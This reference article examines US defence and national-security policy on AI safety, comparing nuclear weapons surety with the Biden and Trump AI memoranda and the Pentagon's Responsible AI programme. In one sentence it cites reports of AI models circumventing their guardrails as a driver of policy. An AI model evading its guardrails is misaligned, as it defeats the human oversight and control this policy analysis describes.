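# US Government Policy on AI Safety and Surety for Defence and National Security

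## What safety, assurance and surety mean

US government policy on AI safety for defence and national security consists of the laws, presidential directives, departmental rules, test programmes and budgets meant to ensure that AI used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies works as intended and does no unintended harm. It covers software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, sorts intercepted messages, plans supply routes or helps steer weapons. It also has to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which commercial laboratories build and sell to the government much as they do to other customers. The largest user is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

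Critics often call this policy embryonic. The US government's regime for nuclear weapons safety offers a mature policy to compare it with. For more than half a century, that regime has aimed to stop nuclear weapons from going off by accident or without orders. The people who run it call this aim "surety", a less familiar and broader term than safety or assurance.

### A tank-finder in fog

Suppose an army buys software that finds tanks in drone video. The software correctly labels 98% of the vehicles in the maker's test images, which were all taken on clear days. Then the drone flies into fog, and the software labels an ambulance as a tank.

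Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions. The tank-finder is reliable on clear days and unreliable in fog, so a reliability figure means little unless it specifies the weather. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's failure or unintended behaviour. A system can have one without the other. If the tank-finder switches itself off in fog and the crew identifies vehicles by eye, it is unreliable but quite safe. If it identifies 98 vehicles in 100 correctly but mistakes the other two, both ambulances, for tanks, and the crew fires based on its labels, it is fairly reliable but unsafe. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, makes the same distinction, with safety concerning how things fail and reliability concerning what has to work.

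Security is protection against people who mean harm, such as an enemy who adds false labels to the training data. Control over use concerns who may switch the system on and on whose orders.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in its intended use. The army in the example never had assurance, because it mistook evidence about flying on clear days for evidence about flying in general. A system can also be safe without anyone having assurance of it, because assurance depends on what people have grounds to believe. The work that supplies those grounds is called testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV).

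Surety is the combined guarantee of safety, security, reliability and control over use. Official definitions vary, and according to a footnote in the handbook, the nuclear community has no universally accepted one. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that governs the building and handling of warheads, includes safety, security and use control but not reliability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also includes preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", which covers part of reliability. The broader definition is more useful for AI because, without a reliability requirement, a system could qualify as safe by doing nothing.

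### How nuclear surety works

Insiders sum up the aim as the "always/never" rule. A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. These requirements are in tension, because every switch that blocks an accidental detonation is one more part that can fail in war. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver of Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, recounts that when the laboratory's engineers pressed for an extra safety device on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would reduce reliability.

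Accidents shifted the argument. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two nuclear bombs aboard. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material and drew wide public attention. Officials at the time could not even agree on what they were measuring. Some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, others folded in the chance of the accident itself, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, to a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter with limits that the Department of Energy restated in August 2026 in nearly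 the same form:

- In normal conditions, before the weapon receives the signals that enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, and again before those signals, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

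The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets a looser limit of one in 10,000 for a warhead that is in flight but has not yet received its final arming signal.

Sandia's safety engineers concluded in the late 1960s that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, so they changed the design instead. A barrier now isolates the parts that can cause a detonation from stray electrical energy. Switches known as strong links let power through only when they receive a complex signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce. Weak links, which the weapon needs to work, fail early in a fire and leave it inert. Engineers multiply the failure rates of these safeguards to estimate the overall risk. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand accidents, both will fail together once in a million, and three will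 do so once in a billion, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. Weaver warns that this independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. In 1990, two decades after the engineers proposed the new design, only half the stockpile had it.

Nuclear weapons surety depends on rules and people as well as hardware. The Department of Energy requires two independent safeguards against every credible path to an accidental detonation. An operation with only one needs the personal approval of the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security. Study groups evaluate each operation, and contractors have the authority and the duty to refuse work they judge unsafe. The military services must certify procedures, people, equipment and software before use, recertify them after any significant modification, and inspect nuclear units at least every 24 months. Control over use rests on the President's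 sole authority to order it, coded locks, and a rule that at least two authorised people must be present during work on a weapon.

Independent review is the weakest part of the model. The official who oversees the safety evaluations works inside the National Nuclear Security Administration, the same agency that builds the warheads. On the military side, each service convenes its own study groups, which under the Department of Defense manual have "no oversight responsibility". The Departments of Defense and Energy must each reach a judgment on the same weapons, which partly makes up for this weakness.

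### Three million trials

An AI developer who wanted to meet the one-in-a-million limit by testing alone would face a simple sum. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, the tester needs a clean run so long that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

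(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999999 ≈ 2,995,731.

That is about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute, day and night. For one in a billion, it is about three billion trials.

With AI, even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes independent trials. A drone camera that shoots 30 frames a second records three million frames in 28 hours, but frames from one flight share the same light, ground and weather. If 1,000 flights supply 3,000 frames each, and the frames of a flight succeed or fail together, the tester has only 1,000 trials. A test with no failures then shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of flights go wrong. A larger fleet does not help much, since every drone runs the same software and has the same flaws.

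The calculation also assumes that conditions in use match those in the test. Suppose the tank-finder errs once in a hundred million images on clear days and once in ten in fog, and that fog accounts for 2% of flying time. Its overall error rate is then about 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500, yet three million clear-day trials would almost certainly have found no errors. War makes the mismatch worse, because the enemy can influence the conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, points out that crises and wars are rare and mostly unlike one another, so most of the data available for training comes from peacetime. A missile's guidance software might be trained on the defences an enemy shows in peacetime and those that planners expect in war, then encounter different ones. Retraining also changes the system,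 so strictly speaking the count of test trials has to start again.

### What other industries do

Makers of aircraft, cars and medicines have faced versions of this problem for decades. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, surveyed their methods and listed five approaches to surety:

- find and fix faults before fielding, the emphasis in conventional weapons;
- reject most candidates, as drug regulators do;
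- detect failures as they happen and respond;
- approve small numbers or limited functions and watch how they perform, as with self-driving cars;
- penalise the suppliers of faulty products through liability and recalls.

Every safety-critical industry uses all five in some mixture, and only some of them depend on testing before use.

Many of these industries also set requirements by "safety integrity levels", which are roughly bands of tolerable failure rates. Aviation's bands run from one failure in a thousand hours for minor functions to one in a billion hours for those whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Cars have a narrower range, from one in a million hours to one in a hundred million. Lohn places weapons targeting among the less demanding aviation levels, but even the lowest is hard for AI to meet. Software that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an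 hour, so one error in a thousand hours requires an accuracy of 99.999997%. The best image classifiers of 2020 erred more than once in a hundred images, though models have improved since.

That comparison is a little unfair, as Lohn acknowledges, because the levels apply to whole systems, and a sound system can contain unsound parts. A second sensor can check the camera, a human can step in, or the commander can keep the drone on the ground in bad weather. Lohn also doubts that AI is as brittle as its reputation suggests. In an experiment with five image classifiers, Lohn blurred, darkened, speckled or partly covered a thousand pictures in ten ways at ten strengths. Accuracy often fell gradually rather than suddenly. Many small obstructions, like snow, reduced it more than one large obstruction that hid the same area. If fog behaves like blur, the tank-finder will get gradually less accurate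 as fog thickens, and a certifier has to know both how quickly accuracy falls and how often fog occurs. Lohn therefore suggests a new kind of integrity level, with a permitted failure rate for each degree of departure from the training conditions. Software that detects the fog is not enough where there is no safe way to stop, as in a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

### Five tests of a mature policy

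The nuclear case suggests five tests for judging a policy on military AI. The tests are this reference's own and have no official standing.

| Test | Question for AI policy | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A binding requirement | Must anyone comply? | Orders that bind officials and, through their contracts, contractors |
| An independent body | Does someone outside the programme check the work? | Safety study groups and a second department's judgment |
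| An agreed standard of evidence | Do builder and checker know beforehand what counts as proof? | Numerical limits and two independent safeguards |
| Steady money and staff | Do funds and trained people last from year to year? | Required research, surveillance of the stockpile and training |
| The power to halt use | Can someone stop the system, and would they? | Contractors' duty to refuse unsafe work; no use without certification |

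Weaver gives the reason for including money and staff. The laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. When work began on a refurbished warhead in the mid-2000s, the rules had survived better than the knowledge behind them, and new engineers had to track down why their predecessors had made particular safety choices.

The tests use the institutions of nuclear surety but not its numbers, because the analogy fails in several places. A warhead sits idle for almost its whole life, so its designers can make it inert by default. A tank-finder is useful only while it is giving answers, and shutting down a missile-defence system may itself be disastrous. Nuclear safety also rests on physical facts, such as the temperature at which a part melts, so an engineer can explain why a weak link fails before a strong link. Engineers have no comparable explanation for why software mistook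 an ambulance for a tank. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the knowledge in a machine-learning system lies in a vast set of numbers from which people generally cannot extract comprehensible rules.

The government commissions and keeps every warhead, whereas private firms build the leading AI models and revise them on their own schedule. The stakes also vary far more with AI. Software that predicts when a lorry needs a new gearbox does not need a one-in-a-million guarantee. Lin proposes judging each use by factors such as how much harm a mistake would do, how long a human has to review the output, and whether anyone can compare the output with a known truth. A mature AI policy would have to grade its demands in a similar way, as aviation does. The nuclear limits hardly need such grading because they are meant to prevent a single kind of catastrophe.

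### Official vocabulary and who makes the rules

The two US directives that define surety use it as a nuclear term, and they cover AI only as part of a nuclear weapon or the systems around it. McDonnell and colleagues also use the word in that sense, suggesting that AI might improve the surety of warheads, for instance by spotting defective parts in the supply chain. Lohn, a scholar, applies the term to AI itself, but it is unclear whether any US policy document does. Officials more often speak of "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, of assurance and TEVV, and, for autonomous weapons, of "appropriate levels of human judgment". These terms leave a good deal open. Lin observes that the political declaration on military AI that the Biden administration promoted abroad left each state to decide what "responsible" and "appropriate" mean.

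How binding these terms are depends on who issues them. The President can direct the whole executive branch through executive orders and national security memoranda, but these reach private companies mainly through contracts or existing statutes. A successor can also revoke them immediately, as President Trump did with President Biden's executive order on AI. The Pentagon's directives, instructions and manuals bind its own components, and it can bind suppliers through contracts.

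The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which evaluates commercial models and develops guidance. The department's strongest power over companies is export control, and it has no authority over weapons. The Director of National Intelligence issues directives for the whole intelligence community. The director of the National Security Agency sets minimum security standards for national security systems, the federal networks used for intelligence, military command and weapons. These systems follow different rules from civilian federal networks.

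Congress can turn any of this into law, most often through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It also controls funding, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on its behalf. A statutory duty stays in force when the president changes, until Congress repeals it or lets it expire.

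## Presidential directives on AI in national security, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's administration spent a year writing detailed rules that prohibited some uses of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies and required checks on the riskiest of the others. President Trump's administration left those rules formally in force for more than sixteen months, then replaced them in June 2026 with a shorter memorandum that leaves most of the detail for officials to write later. By early December, those officials had apparently not published the main policy.

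### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, dealt mostly with commercial developers and civilian government. Section 4.8 required a separate national security memorandum on how agencies should adopt AI and how adversaries might use it, as the law firm Covington noted in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Biden signed that memorandum on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called it the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI in national security and managing the risks, SecurityWeek reported.

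Memorandum 25 covered two kinds of testing. The first checks whether a frontier model could help someone do harm. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main contact for companies willing to submit models for such tests. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy had the same time to "seek to develop" tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The second kind checks whether AI that an agency wants to use will do the job properly. Memorandum 25 left that to the agency, under rules in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

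Only the deadlines of 60 days or less fell within Biden's term. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on returning to office in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the new order as an instruction to end every measure Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race for global dominance and called for removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". Its three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy.

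Memorandum 25 and its framework nonetheless formally remained in effect. Trump's officials kept part of the Biden approach even for civilian agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, also writes AI rules for those agencies, and in April 2025 it replaced its Biden-era guidance with memorandum M-25-21. The new guidance still requires a Chief AI Officer in each agency and risk management for high-impact uses, according to the summary in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. It is unclear how closely national security agencies followed the 2024 framework in these months.

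### What the 2024 framework required

The framework sorted uses of AI by risk and prohibited nine of them, some only under certain conditions. Agencies could not remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without "rigorous testing and assurance" and oversight by trained staff. They also could not use it to infer a person's religion from biometric data alone or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, and they could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader. Some of the prohibitions added little to existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech, which covered only conduct that was already illegal.

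The framework's next category after prohibited uses was "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks. Agencies had to presume that seven listed kinds of activity were high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09. The tank-finding software described earlier would have come under that directive if it helped steer a missile. If it only labelled video for analysts, it would have counted as high-impact only when its labels were a principal basis for a risky decision.

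Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following a set of minimum practices before any high-impact use. The main ones were to:

- weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and record the ways the AI might fail;
- check whether the data covered the range of inputs the AI would meet in the real world;
- test the system in a realistic setting;
- have someone not directly involved in its development evaluate it;
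- train operators in its limits and guard against excessive trust in its output;
- keep monitoring it once in use.

The data check alone should have exposed the lack of foggy images in the tank-finder's data. But the wording was weaker in places than the list suggests. The practices were mandatory ("shall"), but the instruction not to use a system that failed its test was only a recommendation ("should not use"). Independent evaluation was required only "to the extent practicable", and the agency's own Chief AI Officer could be the evaluator. None of the practices had a numerical threshold, so each agency decided how much testing was enough.

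Under the waiver rules reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice for a particular system for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is a broad ground. But the officer could not delegate the decision and had to notify the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year, which would have given outsiders a rough measure of how seriously agencies took the rules.

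### What Memorandum 11 changed

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, on 5 June 2026. It "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. It has four pillars: faster adoption of AI, adaptation of commercial and open-source products, assurance, and accountability through the chain of command.

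| Provision | Memorandum 25 and its framework (2024) | Memorandum 11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, some conditional | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A definition and seven presumed examples | No such category |
| Required risk practices | A minimum list before any high-impact use | General requirements for all AI, with details left to later policy |
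| Testing | Realistic tests by the agency using the AI, plus tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Standard TEVV methods, and plans for a test range |
| Waivers | From risk practices, for up to a year, renewable | From the duty to end certain suppliers' contracts, for up to a year |
| Reporting | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, and yearly progress reports to the President for at least five more years | Written notice of each contract waiver, with other reporting left to later policy |
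| Who acts, and by when | Department heads issue guidance within 180 days | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems issue a policy within 90 days; the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence submit test methods within 120 |

In 2024 a waiver let an agency skip a safety check, but under Memorandum 11 it lets an agency keep a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to end because of repeated conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies. Breaking Defense saw this clause as aimed at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. The memorandum's published text has no counterpart to the nuclear prohibition, so any such limit now has to come from other law or policy.

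The memorandum uses "shall" for firm duties and "should" for weaker ones. The assurance pillar covers all AI that national security agencies adopt, which is broader than the high-impact category. Agencies "shall assure" that these systems "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is easier than showing that they are reliable. "Rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV, "shall be implemented", but the White House names no official to implement them and sets no date. Most of the duties that do have a named official and a deadline are to produce documents, such as those under which officials "shall issue" a policy or "shall submit" test methods. A roadmap for computing facilities "should include" a test range, a planned site for trying out national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

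Memorandum 25 also contained some loosely worded duties. The AI Safety Institute had to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, which companies could decline. But the memorandum set deadlines for some tests. The Department of Energy had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after receiving the model. Memorandum 11 sets no deadline for testing any particular system.

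### Robust, steerable and controllable

The White House defines each of the four qualities that national security AI should have:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions the system was meant for.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
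- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed".

The tank-finder would be robust if it still worked acceptably in fog, and controllable if the crew could notice when it started to go wrong and switch it off. Steerability matters more for a general-purpose model, which may pursue a task in ways nobody intended. Developers shape its behaviour through training and instructions, and it is steerable if it keeps to the objectives its users set.

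Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls this standard "precise" in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, published with one by Michael Horowitz (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Nguyen argues that in practice it means agencies test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and can cut it off when it goes wrong. That is a reasonable reading of the memorandum's intent, but the definitions are precise only about which qualities matter and set no minimum for any of them. "A level of performance" could mean either 99% or 60% accuracy in fog. Lohn's graded failure rates would be one way to set minimums.

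The published memorandum does not use the word "safety", whereas Biden's memorandum defined AI safety broadly enough to include malicious use as well as accidents. The change is partly in wording, since a reliable and controllable system is less likely to cause accidental harm, but reliability alone does not make a system safe. The White House also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and recovering from malfunctions, but no instruction in the published text uses the term.

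Memorandum 11 requires agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, because a supplier that could shut down software during an operation would itself be a danger. But the rule also means that a supplier that discovers a serious fault must get approval before fixing or suspending the system. Memorandum 11 gives suppliers no way to stop unsafe use that is comparable to the nuclear contractors' duty to refuse unsafe work, although refusing work is different from remotely disabling a fielded system.

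### Who writes the detailed rules

OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for such systems, are to write the detailed rules. They had 90 days to issue "an appropriate policy" on AI in national security systems, with requirements for implementation and reporting. The policy must match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as is appropriate. Those rules require safeguards for high-impact AI, so something like the 2024 category could return.

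A week after Memorandum 11, Trump re-established the committee through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Its members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the National Security Agency, each represented by a subordinate, in most cases a chief information officer. Agencies that own or operate national security systems "shall comply" with the committee's directives, so its rules on AI could be binding across the government. It can also order an agency to take "any lawful action" over a system to counter a threat to information security. This is close to a power to halt use, but it is aimed at hackers and spies and probably does not cover software that is secure but unreliable, such as a targeting system that misidentifies ambulances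 as tanks. The committee is also not very independent, because three of its four members represent organisations that use AI for military or intelligence work.

The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The methods must cover how to check that high-security AI systems meet requirements and how to maintain those systems afterwards. A separate strategy on AI risk management and assurance was due at the same time.

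The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadline on 3 October. By early December, OMB and the committee had apparently not published their policy, and the Pentagon had apparently not published the update to Directive 3000.09 that Trump had ordered within 90 days. Officials may have finished either document without publishing it. The TEVV methods are even harder for outsiders to track, because White House officials review them before publication and will publish them only "where appropriate".

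The delay matters because Trump rescinded the old framework without waiting for its replacement. Since 5 June, no published presidential framework has listed the checks an agency must complete before using high-impact AI in a national security system. Departments may still have their own rules, but it is unclear whether the "associated guidance" Trump rescinded includes what they wrote under Memorandum 25.

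### More rigour, more caution or fewer guardrails

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents Memorandum 11 as a way to give the military and intelligence agencies the most advanced and reliable AI while ensuring responsible use. It accuses Memorandum 25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The first charge has some basis, at least on the administration's own terms, because the 2024 framework directed Chief AI Officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance. The second has little support in the text, since Biden had told a procurement working group to recommend ways to keep the AI market competitive and give the government access to a wide range of systems.

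Memorandum 11 adds to the framework it replaced by extending assurance to all AI and ordering one set of standard test methods, which could help agencies compare results. But the administration removed existing requirements before writing their replacements. Until the new methods are available and agencies have to use them, the memorandum is less rigorous in practice than the earlier framework.

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in Memorandum 11 and in an executive order of 2 June on voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Klare attributes the shift to reports of AI models circumventing their guardrails, the dispute with Anthropic, and the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find flaws in software. Memorandum 11 does put more weight on testing than Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan, as Klare describes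 them. But Klare treats its call for "rigorous" testing as a departure from earlier guidance, although Memorandum 25 and its framework already required testing and were still in force. The ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" mostly restates existing limits. The threat to end contracts restrains suppliers and also leaves the government freer to use AI as it wishes. The caution Klare sees is therefore clearer in the 2026 statements of Trump's officials than in the requirements placed on agencies.

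The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues the opposite in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It points out that the 2024 framework prohibited certain uses, identified others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices, and that Memorandum 11 has no such framework. The memorandum's text supports this. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), from Small Wars Journal, also finds no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, which leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads. When EPIC published its criticism, four days after the signing, the administration could have answered that the replacement was coming, but that answer has become weaker since September.

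EPIC also objects that the phrase "American citizens" leaves out noncitizens, many of whom have constitutional and privacy protections. This objection is less persuasive, because the same passage requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution without limiting that requirement to citizens, and a memorandum cannot take away rights that the Constitution or a statute grants. The wording could still influence officials' priorities.

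Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, sees "more continuity than change". This is true of the principles, since both presidents wanted faster adoption, reliable systems and human commanders who answer for the results, but the procedures changed. Under the 2024 framework, an agency had to test a high-impact system before using it and should not use one that failed. Memorandum 11 allows adoption and assurance to proceed at the same time, and its published text does not make a failed test a reason to stop. Nguyen is only partly right that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body and Trump has brought it in-house. Memorandum 11 did end the civilian role in testing models for dangerous capabilities, as it gives the Commerce Department no task, but Memorandum 25 had already made each agency responsible for testing the AI it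 planned to use.

### Why a directive is a weak foundation

A president can do little to bind a successor. Biden's Memorandum 25 required several departments to report on their progress within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and then every year for at least five years. Trump rescinded it after nineteen months, before the second round of reports was due, and the next president could end Memorandum 11 just as quickly. Some directives survive for decades. The security of national security systems rested on a 1990 directive until June 2026, by which time it had outlasted five presidents. When Trump re-established the committee, he used a single sentence to rescind both that directive and one that Biden had issued in 2022.

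People outside the executive branch can do little to enforce such a directive while it lasts. The 2024 framework and Memorandum 11 both include the standard disclaimer that they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. If an agency fielded an untested targeting aid, a soldier or civilian it harmed could not sue the agency for breaking the memorandum, and would need a claim under a statute, the Constitution or some other source of law. Enforcement therefore depends on the President and on officials who answer to the President, who may also be pressing for faster adoption. Horowitz argues that a system of human accountability works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks.

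Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder still. Memorandum 25 had a classified annex, partly on countering adversaries' use of AI, and Trump ordered one for Memorandum 11 within 90 days. Readers of the public text cannot tell whether an annex adds safeguards or exceptions, though there are good reasons to hide how the government tests a model's ability to attack computer networks. Agencies must also carry out Memorandum 11 "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress can limit the order by withholding funds, without repealing it.

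Directives can change faster than statutes, which Congress may take years to amend. Trump ordered yearly reviews of the weapons directive and agency guidance to keep up with the technology. But a president cannot revoke a statute, so Nguyen would put the main elements into the annual defence and intelligence legislation. These would include the revised weapons rules, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the assurance mechanisms and money for independent evaluation.

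## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme and the 2026 audit of it

The Pentagon has had its own AI safety policy, called Responsible AI, since 2020. Officials in Trump's first administration adopted its principles, Biden's officials divided the work into 64 tasks, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, redefined the term in January 2026. The programme matters more now that Trump has rescinded the presidential list of checks without publishing a replacement. GAO audited the programme in October 2026 and found that the department had finished a little over half of the tasks and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

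### From five principles to 64 tasks

Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles in February 2020. They followed recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, which had consulted outside experts for 15 months, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. In a memorandum that the Department of Defense (2021) issued the following year, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them for all military AI "of any scale", from office software to autonomous systems:

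- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how to operate it, and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
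- **Governable:** engineers design AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves.

The last two of the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, reliability and governability, come closest to surety as nuclear engineers understand it. Reliability would require an army that defined a tank-detection system's use as "all weather" to test it in fog. Governability requires a way to switch a system off but does not specify who has the authority to do so.

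Hicks then set out six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice.

| Tenet | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Governance | Structures for oversight and accountability, both department-wide and in each component |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and a test framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and policies for managing risk throughout the acquisition of an AI product |
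| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into the formal requirements for new systems |
| Ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, industry and universities |
| Workforce | Recruitment, training and retention of people who understand Responsible AI |

"Components" are the military services, defence agencies and other main parts of the department. Hicks asked a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and their civilian equivalents to turn the tenets into a plan. Its members came from the services, the Joint Staff and more than a dozen other offices, including the Inspector General and the operational test office, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The council had 150 days, until 23 October 2021. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, with its 64 "lines of effort", came out in June 2022, about eight months late.

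The principle "responsible" makes people answerable for AI, and the governance tenet calls for accountability within each component. To put this into practice, a line of effort under that tenet required each component to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, and to find the person and the money itself. It was one of the first lines of effort that components completed. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that the leads had six months from the plan's approval to report any significant barriers to meeting the requirements, including shortcomings in hardware and software.

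An army that completed this task would have someone to ask about the tank-finder, but would not yet know whether it worked, because the task was only to appoint a person. Counting completed tasks therefore measures how much of the programme is in place, not how safe the department's AI is.

### Who gives guidance and who carries it out

The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the components carry it out with their own people and resources. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the audit of 14 October 2026, reports that officials call this arrangement "federated". It makes sense in a department this large, since the Navy, for example, knows more than a central office about what its software has to do at sea. But it also lets components move at different speeds. The department's 2023 AI strategy tells them to implement the strategy based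 partly on "self-assessed maturity levels".

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has aims that can conflict. Its officials told GAO that they were to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. The reasoning is that soldiers will not rely on software they distrust, so good testing makes adoption faster. That holds when a system passes its tests, but if a system for finding tanks fails in fog, the division has a reason to delay it as well as a reason to field it.

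According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the CDAO's place in the Pentagon has changed twice. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the department's Chief Information Officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which would succeed the center and report directly to the deputy secretary. She later said the aim was an "empowered" office. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the directive setting out the CDAO's role was still a draft in June 2024, which left other offices unsure what the CDAO was responsible for. The department has since issued a chartering directive that gives the CDAO primary oversight of policy on developing and deploying AI.

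On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he wanted to unite AI strategy with development, link research more closely to deployment and streamline oversight. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the force would take such a move to mean "This isn't a priority." Supporters said the change would bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield more quickly.

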